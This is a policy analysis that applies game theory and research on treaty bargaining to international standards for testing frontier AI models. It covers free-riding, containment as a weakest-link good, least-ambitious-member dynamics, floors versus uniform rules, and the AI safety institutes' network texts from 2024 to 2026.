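If both states are strict, each receives 2 from its own testing and 2 from its partner's, and gives up 3, which leaves 1. If only one is strict, it receives 2 and gives up 3, while its partner receives 2 and gives up nothing. Each state is therefore better off by 1 if it is lax, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0, although each could have had 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be strict does not solve it, because each state gains by breaking the promise.

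Repeated dealings can help states keep an agreement. Suppose each state stays strict until it catches the other cheating, and is then lax for good. Cheating brings 2 in the first year and nothing afterwards, while keeping the agreement brings 1 every year. If a payoff next year is worth a fraction d of the same payoff this year, keeping the agreement is worth 1 / (1 − d) in total. This is more than 2 when d is greater than one half. If cheating can go unnoticed for two years, d has to be greater than about 0.71. Slow or unreliable checks therefore make the agreement harder to sustain, which matters in Europe, where many safety obligations still rest on developers' own declarations.

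The problem also depends on how much testing improves safety. Let b be the benefit that one state's strict testing gives to each state. When both states are strict, each receives 2b − 3, so strict testing by both is worthwhile only if b is above 1.5. If b is above 3, a state gains from strict testing even if nobody else joins. Free-riding is therefore an obstacle only between those two values. Blomquist and colleagues discuss the case above 3 using the term "privileged group", meaning states with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. They warn that powerful states acting separately could still intensify a race.

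Free-riding is probably a larger obstacle for models that companies use only internally than for those they sell. If the EU makes a provider fix a dangerous product before selling it in Europe, Europeans receive much of the benefit. But a state that supervises an unreleased model capable of attacking computers anywhere pays alone for protection that every country receives. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sees a similar imbalance in preparations for AI accidents, where many people benefit but the burden falls on those who slow development or pay for standby capacity.

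### Containment and the fear of being the only careful state

Some kinds of safety are only as good as the least careful participant. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called these weakest-link public goods. Under the formula in Hirshleifer (1985), *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the amount available to everyone is the smallest individual contribution:

X = min(x₁, x₂, …)

Containing dangerous models, which means preventing their theft, escape or misuse, can work this way. If one state lets such a model leak, its neighbour's precautions may be useless. In the next table, each state gains 4 from safety, but only if both are strict, and being strict lowers a state's payoff by 3, as before.

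| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **A is lax** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Here neither state wants to cheat on a careful partner, since that would reduce its own payoff from 1 to 0. The obstacle is mistrust. If A thinks B will be strict with probability p, being strict gives A an expected payoff of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3

Being lax gives A 0, so A does better by being strict only when 4p − 3 is above 0, that is, when B is more than 75% likely to be strict. A state can want both to be strict and still choose to be lax because it is only 60% sure that its partner will be strict.

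The threshold is the cost of strictness divided by the value of safety, here 3/4, or 75%. If shared tools cut the cost from 3 to 1, the threshold would fall to 25%, which could change whether states settle on strictness or laxity. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models companies that choose between safe and unsafe AI development. At intermediate levels of risk, "everyone safe" and "everyone unsafe" can both be stable, and companies that learn from one another's results settle on whichever is less risky for each of them. In a symmetric two-player game, that is the best choice against a partner who is equally likely to do either. States would therefore settle on laxity at a threshold of 75% and on strictness at 25%. The model describes companies, so applying it to governments is only an analogy.

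Experiments support Hirshleifer's more hopeful view of weakest-link goods. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) expected the least free-riding when the smallest contribution decided the result and the most when the largest did, and their results strongly confirmed this. However, their players moved in turn, so the second player could see what the first had contributed. The weakest-link game is difficult because players have to guess this. States may not get the same reassurance, because containment happens largely out of sight, inside companies and security agencies.

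Containment is also not always a pure weakest-link problem. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of escaping from a lax state and a 2% chance of escaping from a strict one, and the two risks are independent. With two lax states, the chance of at least one escape is 36%. It falls to about 22% if one state becomes strict and to about 4% if both do. One state's effort helps even if the other does nothing, so each is still tempted to free-ride. If the chance of escape from a lax state is instead 90%, the first state to become strict reduces the total only from 99% to about 90%, and the second reduces it to about 4%. The weakest-link table fits best when one lax state is nearly certain to cause the disaster by itself.

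Test design can be close to the opposite case, which Hirshleifer called best-shot, because one institute may develop a good test that everyone else can copy. Others then have little reason to fund a second version. The common method may come from whichever government was willing to do the work, provided it shares the test.

### Telling the problems apart

The three games respond differently when one state acts first and the other can see it.

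| | Choice of method | Free-riding | Mistrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closest match in AI safety** | Test protocols | Strictness of testing | Containment of dangerous models |
| **A visibly acts first** | A uses X, and B follows (3, 2) | A is strict, and B stays lax (−1, 2) | A is strict, and B follows (1, 1) |
| **Inspectors guarantee that both keep their promises** | The choice between X and Y is still open | Both can agree to be strict | Both can agree to be strict |

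The bottom row also shows which states do not want the agreement at all. If B valued each state's strict testing at 1 instead of 2 in the free-riding game, it would gain 2 and lose 3 when both states were strict, for a net payoff of −1. B would refuse even a perfectly enforced treaty, because it does better when both are lax. Such a government has different aims from the others, and better inspections would not persuade it to join.

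Real negotiations seldom involve only one of these obstacles. Fearon objects to sorting issues into separate two-state games because in almost every agreement, states must bargain over the terms and then make sure they are kept. For example, if a test protocol sets how many hours a tester must spend on elicitation, the choice of method also determines the test's cost and strictness. A regulator can then defend a cheap test as a matter of scientific judgement, even if it mainly wants to spare domestic developers.

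Scholars also disagree about which game fits the most dangerous systems. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is a trust problem because each state would prefer mutual restraint but would race if it expected the other to. *GT-HarmBench* treats races over capabilities as a prisoner's dilemma, but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, game theorists' term for the kind of trust problem in the containment table. On that view, adopting safe practices is more like containment than free-riding, which is reasonable when one state's precautions achieve little alone.

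Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how the same decision can move from one game to another. They model two states that either race to superintelligence or pause, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. What changes the game is how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely:

- When the perceived cost is low, especially if the states are nearly level, both race.
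- At a higher cost, a mutual pause and a mutual race can both be stable, so the outcome depends on trust.
- When the cost is high enough, both states pause out of self-interest.
- If one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other keeps racing to catch up.

The 15% figure is the team's assumption, based on expert surveys. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The preprint also concerns a halt to development, a much larger sacrifice than adopting a common test. Regulators can still use its broader point that evidence about danger can change the bargaining problem as well as the terms on offer.

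Uncertainty can encourage or discourage cooperation. In Roussel and colleagues' model, moderate doubt about whether anyone can win the race makes a pause more attractive. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay. Better evaluations could reduce this second kind of uncertainty by showing more clearly when a model becomes dangerous. Mengesha also proposes a registry in which companies and governments state in advance how they would respond to particular warning signs. In the containment game, a credible filing would make each state think its partner is more likely to be strict.

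### What the record of AI standards suggests

*Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (Von Ingersleben-Seip, 2023) offers the clearest comparison. Technical experts from rival countries, including the United States and China, readily work together on technical AI standards in transnational standards organisations, but governments are much less willing to cooperate on global ethical standards in international organisations. The study attributes this difference to the participants, the issues they discuss and the type of strategic game they are in, and describes its supporting evidence as preliminary.

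This pattern suggests that differing aims are a larger obstacle than free-riding. Free-riding should have held back technical standards too, because they take work to write and countries that don't take part can often still use them. Governments that shared the same aims but wanted others to carry the burden could readily sign an ethical text and fall short later. Governments that resist the text itself may want different things from it.

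Fearon offers a good reply to this argument. Governments that expect others to ignore an agreement have little reason to negotiate it seriously, so fear of cheating can stop talks before anyone can cheat. Studies of actual negotiations therefore mostly cover cases where states thought enforcement was manageable, which makes bargaining look like the main obstacle. Weak interest in an ethical standard could reflect either fear of cheating or disagreement over terms.

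*Crafting an AI Compass* (Canayaz and Wang, 2024) finds that standards for machine-learning methods, programming languages and data exchange encourage investment, while ethical frameworks on privacy and social effects discourage it. A government that adopts an ethical framework may therefore lose investment to one that does not, which gives governments a reason to free-ride. The study measures how firms behave, so it shows that governments could have this motive, but not that they act on it.

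Von Ingersleben-Seip's comparison also changes the subject, the participants and the kind of organisation together, since experts discuss technical matters in one kind and governments discuss ethics in another. A cleaner test would have governments negotiate a technical standard or experts negotiate an ethical one. IEEE 7000, one of the standards listed in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), comes close to an ethical standard negotiated by experts. It guides engineers in identifying people's values and tracing them through software development. Experts can evidently agree on an ethical standard, at least when it is a procedure that leaves much of the choice of values to its users.

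Disputes over technical methods can also become political. *European standardization in flux* (2026) describes a dilemma for the EU, which has strong reasons to leave the detailed rules of the AI Act to private standards bodies but considers those rules too politically charged to give up control over them. Experts may agree easily on how to score a benchmark when the score has no legal effect. Once the score can determine whether a company may sell its model, the choice of scoring method affects national industries, and governments have more reason to intervene.

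Recent diplomacy gives some support to the idea that governments have different aims, though these are not always about safety. Japan wants each country to choose how it supervises models, and the US administration opposes new AI rules. Both would probably still object even if every other country were guaranteed to comply. But governments have an incentive to exaggerate how little they need a deal, so their public statements are imperfect evidence of what they would accept.

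If the difference in aims is real, the choice of partners matters as much as the design of inspections. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) assesses a group of signatories to the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety. It rates the group high on speed of response and expertise but low on legitimacy, and considers it best suited to standards that reflect like-minded states' values and appetite for risk. A wider group would have more legitimacy, but more governments would have to agree.

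## When does a joint standard sink to the least demanding member's position?

A joint standard is most likely to sink to the least demanding member's position when every member has to consent, nobody can offer anything in exchange for consent, and one rule has to fit all of them. If any of these conditions changes, that member has less control over the result. Arild Underdal described the problem in a 1980 book about managing fisheries in the North-East Atlantic, and political scientists call his claim the law of the least ambitious program.

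### Underdal's law

Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, quote Underdal's claim that "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". He limited the claim to cases where the states can manage the problem only if all the significant parties agree, and where they consider the proposal "only on its own merits", so nobody pays for a vote or trades one for a concession on another issue. He also assumed that governments compare the consequences of each option and care only about their own gains and losses.

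Underdal accepted that these conditions do not always hold and that arguments, payments and political pressure can sometimes move a reluctant government. In 1998 he added that only a state the others cannot do without has a veto. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that took effect even though the United States had repudiated it.

The law limits the group to what its most reluctant member will accept. If that member dislikes the alternative to agreement, it may accept a much more demanding standard than it would choose. People often overstate the law by comparing the group to a convoy that moves at the pace of its slowest ship, which leaves out the difference between what a member would choose and what it will accept.

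Requiring everyone to agree is common in practice. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from the International Regimes Database, which records how environmental agreements work. Unanimity or consensus accounts for 47% of the formal decision rules, but 79% of those that governments actually use. Qualified majority voting, which requires more than half the votes, accounts for 22% of the formal rules but 8% of those used. Governments apparently seek consensus even when a treaty allows them to vote, so a reluctant AI regulator could have a veto in practice even if the agreement doesn't give it one.

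### One rule for five governments

Suppose five governments are negotiating how strict their tests of frontier models should be, and strictness is a single number. They are Members 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, each named after the strictness it wants. Each is one unit worse off for every point between the rule and the strictness it wants. If the talks fail, there is no rule, which counts as a strictness of 0.

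A member that wants strictness w therefore loses |s − w| under a rule of s, and loses w if there is no rule. It prefers any rule between 0 and 2w to no rule, and is indifferent at 2w. Member 2 accepts any rule up to 4, and Member 4 accepts any rule up to 8. The others would accept even stricter rules.

All five can therefore agree on a rule as strict as 4, and even a veto does not force the result down to 2. No member wants less than 2, so the outcome should fall between 2 and 4. If Member 2 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can get 2. If Member 10 can make that offer, it can get 4, or slightly less to be sure of Member 2's vote.

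Hovi and Sprinz use a similar model to show that the order of voting can also decide the result. Suppose the five members vote on two proposals, 2 and 3, and each member can veto either. If they vote on 3 first, Member 2 vetoes it because it knows that the others will accept 2 rather than have no rule. If they vote on 2 first, Member 10 can safely veto it because Member 2 will accept 3 rather than have no rule. The order matters only if members cannot return to a proposal they have rejected, and real negotiators often can.

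Leaving Member 2 out doubles the upper limit to 8, because Member 4 is now the most reluctant member left. But Member 2 then has no rule. Whether the others can accept that depends on how many of the dangerous models are in Member 2's territory.

Majority voting gives 6. Three members want at least 6 and three want at most 6, so no other number can beat it in a direct vote. In the late 1980s, EU talks on catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust, stalled over small cars while every government had a veto. An ambitious rule became possible once governments could decide by majority, although Hovi and Sprinz note that other factors also contributed.

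A payment of 2 to Member 2 can achieve the same result without a vote. Member 2 loses four units under a rule of 6, two more than with no rule, so the payment makes up the difference. Members 6, 8 and 10 each gain two units when the rule rises from 4 to 6, so they can easily afford it. Paying for a rise from 6 to 8 would be harder to justify, because Members 8 and 10 would gain two units each but the other three members would lose two units each.

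Money can also go to the most reluctant government's allies. In the 1980s Britain was the least ambitious party to negotiations over the EU's Large Combustion Plant Directive, which limits pollution from power stations and other large plants. Other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone, and it eventually made concessions. Britain could still have vetoed the directive, which required unanimity, but doing so alone would have been politically harder.

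### When members can keep their own rules

Governments already have their own AI rules or arrangements, so it is unrealistic to assume that failed talks would leave them with no rule. Suppose instead that each government keeps exactly the strictness it wants if the talks fail. A shared rule must then bring some benefit, such as fewer duplicate tests or easier exports. Let that benefit be worth 2 units to each government that joins.

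A government will then join only if the shared rule is no more than two steps from the level it wants. Members 2, 4 and 6 would join a standard of 4, while Members 6, 8 and 10 would join a standard of 8. No standard can include all five, because Members 2 and 10 want levels eight steps apart and one rule can cover a range of only four, so the group splits instead of sinking to the least demanding member's position. Member 6 could join either side, which might make it the most sought-after partner.

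If the benefit of joining rose from 2 to 4, every member could accept a standard of 6. Shared testing tools or easier access to markets could therefore help members agree as much as a compromise over strictness would. Underdal's law is less useful here, because the reluctant government can keep its own rule.

A uniform rule can also lead stricter members to relax their tests. Under a standard of 4, Member 2 tightens its tests by two steps but Member 6 relaxes its own by two, so the average does not change. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, gives a real example from trade. When the European Community adopted a common external tariff, some members had to raise their tariffs on outside products, notably frozen chicken, which made them less open to trade with the rest of the world than before. The United States retaliated, in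 a dispute known as the Chicken War.

### A floor leaves stricter rules alone

Now suppose that 4 is a floor, which members may exceed. Members 4, 6, 8 and 10 already meet it and need not change anything. Member 2 has to tighten its tests by two steps, but the benefit of joining just makes up for this, so all five can take part.

| Arrangement | Member 2 | Member 4 | Member 6 | Member 8 | Member 10 | Lowest | Average |
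|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own rule | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Uniform rule of 4 for Members 2, 4 and 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Uniform rule of 8 for Members 6, 8 and 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Floor of 4 for all five | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 6.4 |

Strict members can keep their own tests, because the floor never requires them to test less. They may gain less from it than from a uniform rule. If Member 10 still insists on its own extra tests, developers save less work and their results remain only partly comparable. But Member 10 gives up nothing by joining, so even a small benefit is enough reason to join.

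Member 2 still limits how high the floor can be. If the benefit of joining fell from 2 to 1, the highest floor it would accept would fall from 4 to 3. At a floor of 6 it would stay out. The wording of a joint standard can therefore sink to what the least demanding member will accept while every government tests at least as strictly as before. In that case, the governments' conduct would not support the weakest-member hypothesis, even though the text alone would appear to.

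The best arrangement depends partly on the danger. If one careless state can cause a disaster by itself, for example by letting a dangerous model escape, the lowest standard in the table matters most. The floor raises it from 2 to 4, while the strict bloc's standard of 8 leaves it at 2. If each state's tests mainly protect its own citizens, a strict bloc is more attractive, at least for its members' citizens.

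### Depth, breadth and the order of admission

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, consider how the choice of founding members affects an agreement's depth, meaning how much cooperation it requires. Gilligan explains their reasoning with eleven states in a line, from the most cooperative to the least. The members choose one policy for everyone by simple majority. If all eleven states join, the policy is what the sixth state wants. If only the five most cooperative join, it is what the third wants. Admitting reluctant states therefore makes the agreement shallower.

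Downs, Rocke and Barsoom advise starting with a small, committed group and admitting others as they become more willing to cooperate. Suppose that, of the five governments, Members 6, 8 and 10 found the group and set the standard at 8, the middle of the three levels they want. They also require a two-thirds majority for any change, the voting rule the three researchers use. When Members 2 and 4 join later, a change needs four votes out of five. Only Members 2, 4 and 6 want a lower standard, so it stays at 8.

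The result can be quite different if all five members start together with no rule and raise the standard one step at a time. Four members support every increase up to 4, but then Member 4 joins Member 2 in opposing any more, and the process stops. In a large group, the strict members have to win the votes to create a strict standard, whereas the founders of a small group can protect one they already have because newcomers would need the votes to change it.

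The weakness of admitting members in sequence is that newcomers may have no reason to join. If they would otherwise keep their own rules, membership at a standard of 8 would have to be worth 4 units to Member 4 and 6 units to Member 2. Sequential admission therefore works only if outsiders change their minds or the benefits grow as the group does. Until they join, the founders get no cooperation from them, which is one reason Gilligan gives for why a deeper agreement is not automatically better. A delay of several years would be especially harmful for AI standards, because the models would change a good deal before the last members joined.

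Gilligan's main objection is that the trade-off between depth and breadth comes from requiring every member to adopt the same policy. He models states that bargain over pollution and can accept different limits. Each state has a level of pollution that it prefers for itself, and wants the others to produce none. Its loss is

(own pollution − preferred level)² + the sum of the squares of the other states' pollution

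In one of his examples, four states each prefer a pollution level of 1 for themselves and a fifth prefers 2, so total pollution without a treaty is 6. A treaty among the first four reduces it to about 3.5. Adding the fifth state makes the treaty deeper as well as broader, and total pollution falls to about 2.2. The fifth state cuts its own pollution by only about a third, but the others value this enough that three of them cut theirs to 0.11, compared with 0.33 in the smaller treaty.

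Participation is easier to secure in the model than it usually is in practice. A treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts it, so the fifth state cannot stay out and benefit from the others' cuts, though it would do slightly better if it could. Gilligan acknowledges that real treaties do not usually need every relevant state to ratify them. Without that requirement, the incentive to free-ride would return, and the broad treaty might be harder to get.

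Separate commitments would also help the five AI regulators. If taking part is still worth 2 to each of them, each could agree to test two steps above the level it prefers. They would then test at 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, raising the average from 6 to 8. Member 2 would make as much extra effort as Member 10 without having to reach the same level.

This solution works for the amount of testing but less well for the method. Gilligan accepts that the trade-off returns when an agreement's purpose is a single policy, as with a common currency. Comparable tests similarly need a common method, so regulators could agree on one and let each government decide how many risks to test for and what result is acceptable.

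An agreement that avoids the trade-off at first may still face it later. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines whether an organisation becomes less able to promote cooperation as new states join. It tests for this in the world trade system, where members customarily decide by consensus. The same concern applies to any AI coalition that gives each newcomer a veto over future changes.

### The joint-decision trap

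The examples so far concern how governments create a standard. Scharpf (1988) asks in *The Joint-Decision Trap* why they find it so hard to improve one later. He wanted to explain why the European Community of the 1980s neither progressed much nor fell apart, and found a similar pattern in West Germany, where the federal government and the states had to agree on some policies.

The trap arises when the central body's decisions depend directly on the agreement of the member governments and that agreement must be unanimous or nearly so. The outcome then depends heavily on what happens when they fail to agree. Before a common policy exists, each government goes its own way, so the members will create one only if it benefits all of them. Once the policy exists and nobody can easily leave, failure to agree keeps it in place, so a single government can preserve it long after it has stopped working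 well.

Suppose the five governments have adopted a uniform rule of 4 that only a unanimous vote can change. Models then become more dangerous, and every government wants tests one step stricter than before. Member 2 now wants 3, but the rule is already at 4, so it vetoes any increase and the rule does not change. If Member 2 later wants 5, it will accept an increase to at most 6, even though the strictest member by then wants 13.

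Scharpf's main European example is the Common Agricultural Policy, which kept farm prices high. It began as a compromise between France, which wanted access to a larger market for its farmers, and Germany, which wanted to protect its farmers' incomes. The high prices encouraged farmers to produce more than they could sell, and the Community had to buy the surplus. The cost rose from just over 6 billion European currency units in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Governments agreed to limited reforms in 1984, when the Community was running out of money and needed unanimous consent to raise more.

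Requiring unanimity can also protect a demanding rule, because it favours whatever rule already exists. The existing rule is the least ambitious option only if nobody is proposing to weaken it. In negotiations over the EU treaties in 1996 and 1997, the United Kingdom led a group of governments that wanted to limit the effects of the European Court of Justice's rulings. Hovi and Sprinz point out that this was the least ambitious proposal, because it would have reduced cooperation below its existing level. It failed because it could not win unanimous support.

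A joint test can become useless even if no member votes to weaken it. A benchmark that separated safe models from dangerous ones last year may do so poorly once every new model gets a high score. If one member can veto its replacement, the standard may look as strict as before but detect far fewer dangerous models.

Scharpf thinks governments can avoid the trap if they treat the issue as a common problem and stop calculating their individual gains. A sense of shared vulnerability helps, and he cites research that uses it to explain why smaller European states agree more easily than larger ones. He also warns that this approach is fragile, because honest disagreement about the goal can look like betrayal.

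Members can also escape the trap by leaving or threatening to leave. Scharpf describes how Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher won significant changes because their threats to leave the Community were taken seriously. The trap is therefore weaker in a voluntary network of AI institutes than in the Community he studied. A member can keep using its own better test while the group argues about the common one, as long as it has not given up the power to do so.

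Reform from inside can fail even with powerful supporters. In 2003, Germany set up a high-level commission to reform its federal system, but the commission did not reach agreement. *No exit from the joint decision trap?* (Scharpf, 2005) discusses asymmetric arrangements as an alternative, in which not every government would need the same powers. AI regulators could similarly let the most capable institutes adopt new tests first.

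### Links, opt-outs and later tightening

Governments can avoid the least demanding member's veto by negotiating several issues together. A government that wants light testing may want more disclosure than the others, or better access to their testing tools. If a clause on one of these is worth 2 units to Member 2, it has the same effect as a payment of 2 and makes a testing standard of 6 acceptable. Underdal's law does not cover this case, because Member 2 no longer judges the testing rule on its merits alone.

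In Scharpf's example of such a deal, Germany accepted the agricultural policy partly in exchange for a common market in industrial goods, which favoured its exporters. Linking the two made agreement possible, but it also made a bad farm policy harder to change. Once governments expect a concession for every vote, they may hold up a useful technical change to get one.

He also identifies losses that are hard to compensate. Some are qualitative, such as a loss of sovereignty or autonomy, and others are too uncertain to price. Sometimes the situation leaves everyone worse off, so no one gains enough to compensate the losers. The first two problems are likely to arise with AI. A government can estimate how much a testing team costs, but it would struggle to name a price for letting foreign officials see a model that its intelligence agencies use.

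An opt-out lets a member stay in the agreement but exempts it from a particular rule. If Member 2 opts out of the testing standard in the original example, the other four can go up to 8, the same limit as if they had left Member 2 out of the agreement, but Member 2 can still share incident reports and help develop tests. Opt-outs and rights to object make up 10% of the formal decision rules in the International Regimes Database and 7% of those that governments use. They keep the standard from being weakened but don't make the exempt member more careful.

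Governments can also start with an easy rule and tighten it later. This is risky if every change needs unanimity, because Scharpf's trap then applies as soon as the easy rule is adopted. The Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer deals with this by letting a three-fourths majority adopt an amendment when the parties cannot reach consensus. Under such a rule, four of the five governments could raise a standard from 2 to 5 in a single vote, because Members 4, 6, 8 and 10 all prefer 5 to 2.

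Member 2 might anticipate this and refuse to join, since a rule of 5 is worse for it than no rule. To join, it would need a benefit in return, an opt-out, or a limit on how far each vote could raise the standard. *Against Consent* argues that defenders of the consent requirement give too much weight to how it protects states and too little to how it blocks cooperation. This describes the strict members' complaint well. But a government usually has to consent to majority voting before it is bound by it, so reluctant states must still be persuaded, just at an earlier stage.

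Supporters of broad, shallow agreements think a modest start is worth accepting to get everyone to take part. Bodansky (2016), in *The Paris Climate Change Agreement*, considers the 2015 Paris Agreement's comparatively modest approach a firmer foundation than the more ambitious Kyoto Protocol. Brunnée (2020), in *International Environmental Law and Climate*, finds it ironic that Paris eased some of the constraints of state sovereignty by putting each state's sovereignty over its own policies first. Bodansky also thought it far too early to say whether the agreement would succeed, so Paris mainly supports the claim that modest terms help get states to join.

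For the five governments, the shallowest useful agreement might be a floor of 2 with a duty to share results. It would not change anyone's testing at first, but it would produce useful evidence. If Member 2 concluded from the shared results that it should want 4, and membership was still worth 2, it would accept a floor of 6. If it did not change its mind, the floor would stay low, but the other members could keep their stricter rules. A shallow uniform rule is much riskier, because the stricter members would have to relax their tests while waiting for the least demanding member to reconsider.

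### When a floor becomes a ceiling

A floor loses its advantage if people treat the minimum as sufficient. In the example, Members 6, 8 and 10 might gradually reduce their tests to the common floor of 4. All five governments would then test at 4, and the average would fall from 6.4 to 4. That is well below their average of 6 without any agreement, even though the least demanding member would test more strictly than before.

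The law itself can cause a joint standard to sink. A common market may need a single rule, so its members can lose the power to set their own, even when they cannot agree on an effective replacement. Scharpf found that in some areas, transferring regulatory powers to the European level had mainly frustrated more aggressive national efforts to control pollution or protect consumers. A minimum standard that explicitly lets members set stricter rules avoids this legal problem.

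Even if the law does not change, developers could treat a joint minimum standard as the most they have to do. A company could agree to the joint test when dealing with an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation, such as Britain's, and refuse anything more, arguing that several governments have already accepted that test as adequate. The institute would then have to persuade the company that its additional tests were necessary. The EU AI Office would be less exposed to this because it can compel companies to cooperate.

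Legislators could have the same effect. A parliament that wants to regulate frontier models but lacks technical staff might copy the joint minimum into law instead of a stricter test. A finance ministry might ask why its institute needs money for tests that the international standard does not require. These are still predictions for frontier AI, and the minimum could instead raise standards, since a country with no tests might adopt it as a first step. A regulator could check these predictions by comparing the access and testing time developers gave it before and after the joint standard.

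## What has the institutes' network agreed on in writing?

Between May 2024 and July 2026, the governments in the Network agreed on several statements of principle and one practical guide to testing. None of these texts binds a government or a developer. The subject of the texts narrowed over time, from the risks of advanced AI to measuring what models can do.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

The network builds on the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the European Union agreed to on 21 May 2024 and the UK government published. They wanted their testing methods to complement one another and work together. Possible steps included sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harms and incidents, and creating evaluations jointly. They set no deadlines and agreed to share information about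 models only "as appropriate". The UK government's announcement was firmer, describing the statement as a commitment to align work on research, standards and testing.

The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that experts did not yet agree on what red-teaming an AI model involved, or on whether a proper assessment needed other tests. It urged the institutes to start with common ways of testing advanced models, including before release, and to take the results to international standards bodies.

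Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not become founding members, though they were still represented through the EU. In September the US government announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Kenya had no established body for testing frontier models, so its membership widened the gap between the most and least capable members.

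The Network held its founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Members signed a mission statement and presented the results of a first joint test, and the launch brought more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*).

They also endorsed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The European Commission says the EU AI Office coordinated the statement with the UK. Under the statement, a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many kinds of expertise, repeated at intervals, and reproducible. Assessors can decide in advance how much risk is tolerable and link each level of risk to protective measures. They should assess a system during development and before release, then monitor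 it in use.

This is still the Network's most ambitious text in substance, although each member remained free to carry out and adapt its own assessments. Shortly before the meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had suggested that members seek consensus on developers' safety frameworks. The joint statement covered some of the same ideas, such as risk tolerance, but did not set out what a framework should contain.

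### A new name and eight points of consensus

The Network took its present name after a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became Network Coordinator at the same time. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the name change as a response to the pace of AI development and the members' long-term priorities. MLex's headline mentioned the removal of the word "safety". Britain and the United States had already removed it from the names of their own institutes. The American institute has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

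A new name need not mean new work, and the ten members stayed the same. But their next text was about evaluations in general, whether or not these measured a risk. It appeared in February 2026 as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post from Britain's AI Security Institute. Members agreed that evaluators should:

- decide what they are testing for before they begin;
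- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its expected performance in use;
- check the quality of their results even when resources are short;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- support their conclusions with uncertainty estimates and realistic test conditions;
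- consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

Governments would probably not object to any of these, but the five open questions were more contentious. Members had not settled what evaluators should prioritise, what they should share, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it. They also left open whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to harm.

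In 2024 the same members agreed that assessors should connect a suspected risk to its possible effects in the world. The two texts cover different things, so leaving risk models open in 2026 is not necessarily a retreat from that agreement. An evaluator who compares two models' mathematics scores may have no particular harm in mind.

### What the July 2026 guide recommends

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first detailed guide, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades a model's answers.

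Members wrote the guide for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses, and not for developers. They did not specify what access a developer should give an evaluator, so an institute that gets only three days with a finished product can use the guide to test more carefully but not to argue for more time.

**Objectives.** Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. The guide gives the example of answering graduate-level science questions, since "scientific ability" would be too vague. If an ability has several parts, they should measure each one separately. They should also explain why the chosen tasks are good evidence of the ability and what the tasks leave out.

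**Choice of benchmarks.** The guide assumes that evaluators will use existing tests. They should read some of the questions and check whether there are enough for a reliable result. A benchmark is of little use for comparing frontier models if it is saturated, meaning the best models all score too highly to tell apart. It can also mislead if a model has seen the questions in training. Members warn that automation encourages evaluators to measure whatever a machine can grade easily, so evaluators should compare a sample of the automated grades with human judgements.

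**Comparability.** Evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, but they can sometimes obtain those answers differently. An evaluator looking for each model's best performance may need to use different prompts, because a prompt that works well for one model may hide what another can do.

This makes sense for comparing models, but governments would still have trouble comparing one another's results. Suppose a model solves a task on 30% of its attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will record a 30% success rate on average. An institute that allows five attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds will record about 83%, if the attempts are independent. Both could be following the guide, under which institutes choose a method that suits their purpose and document it.

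Evaluators should also keep full logs and record the model version, the settings and the company that served the model. With those records, the two institutes could work out why their scores differed. UK AISI expects the guide to make evaluations more comparable (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). That is plausible if evaluators exchange their records, but the guide does not require them to.

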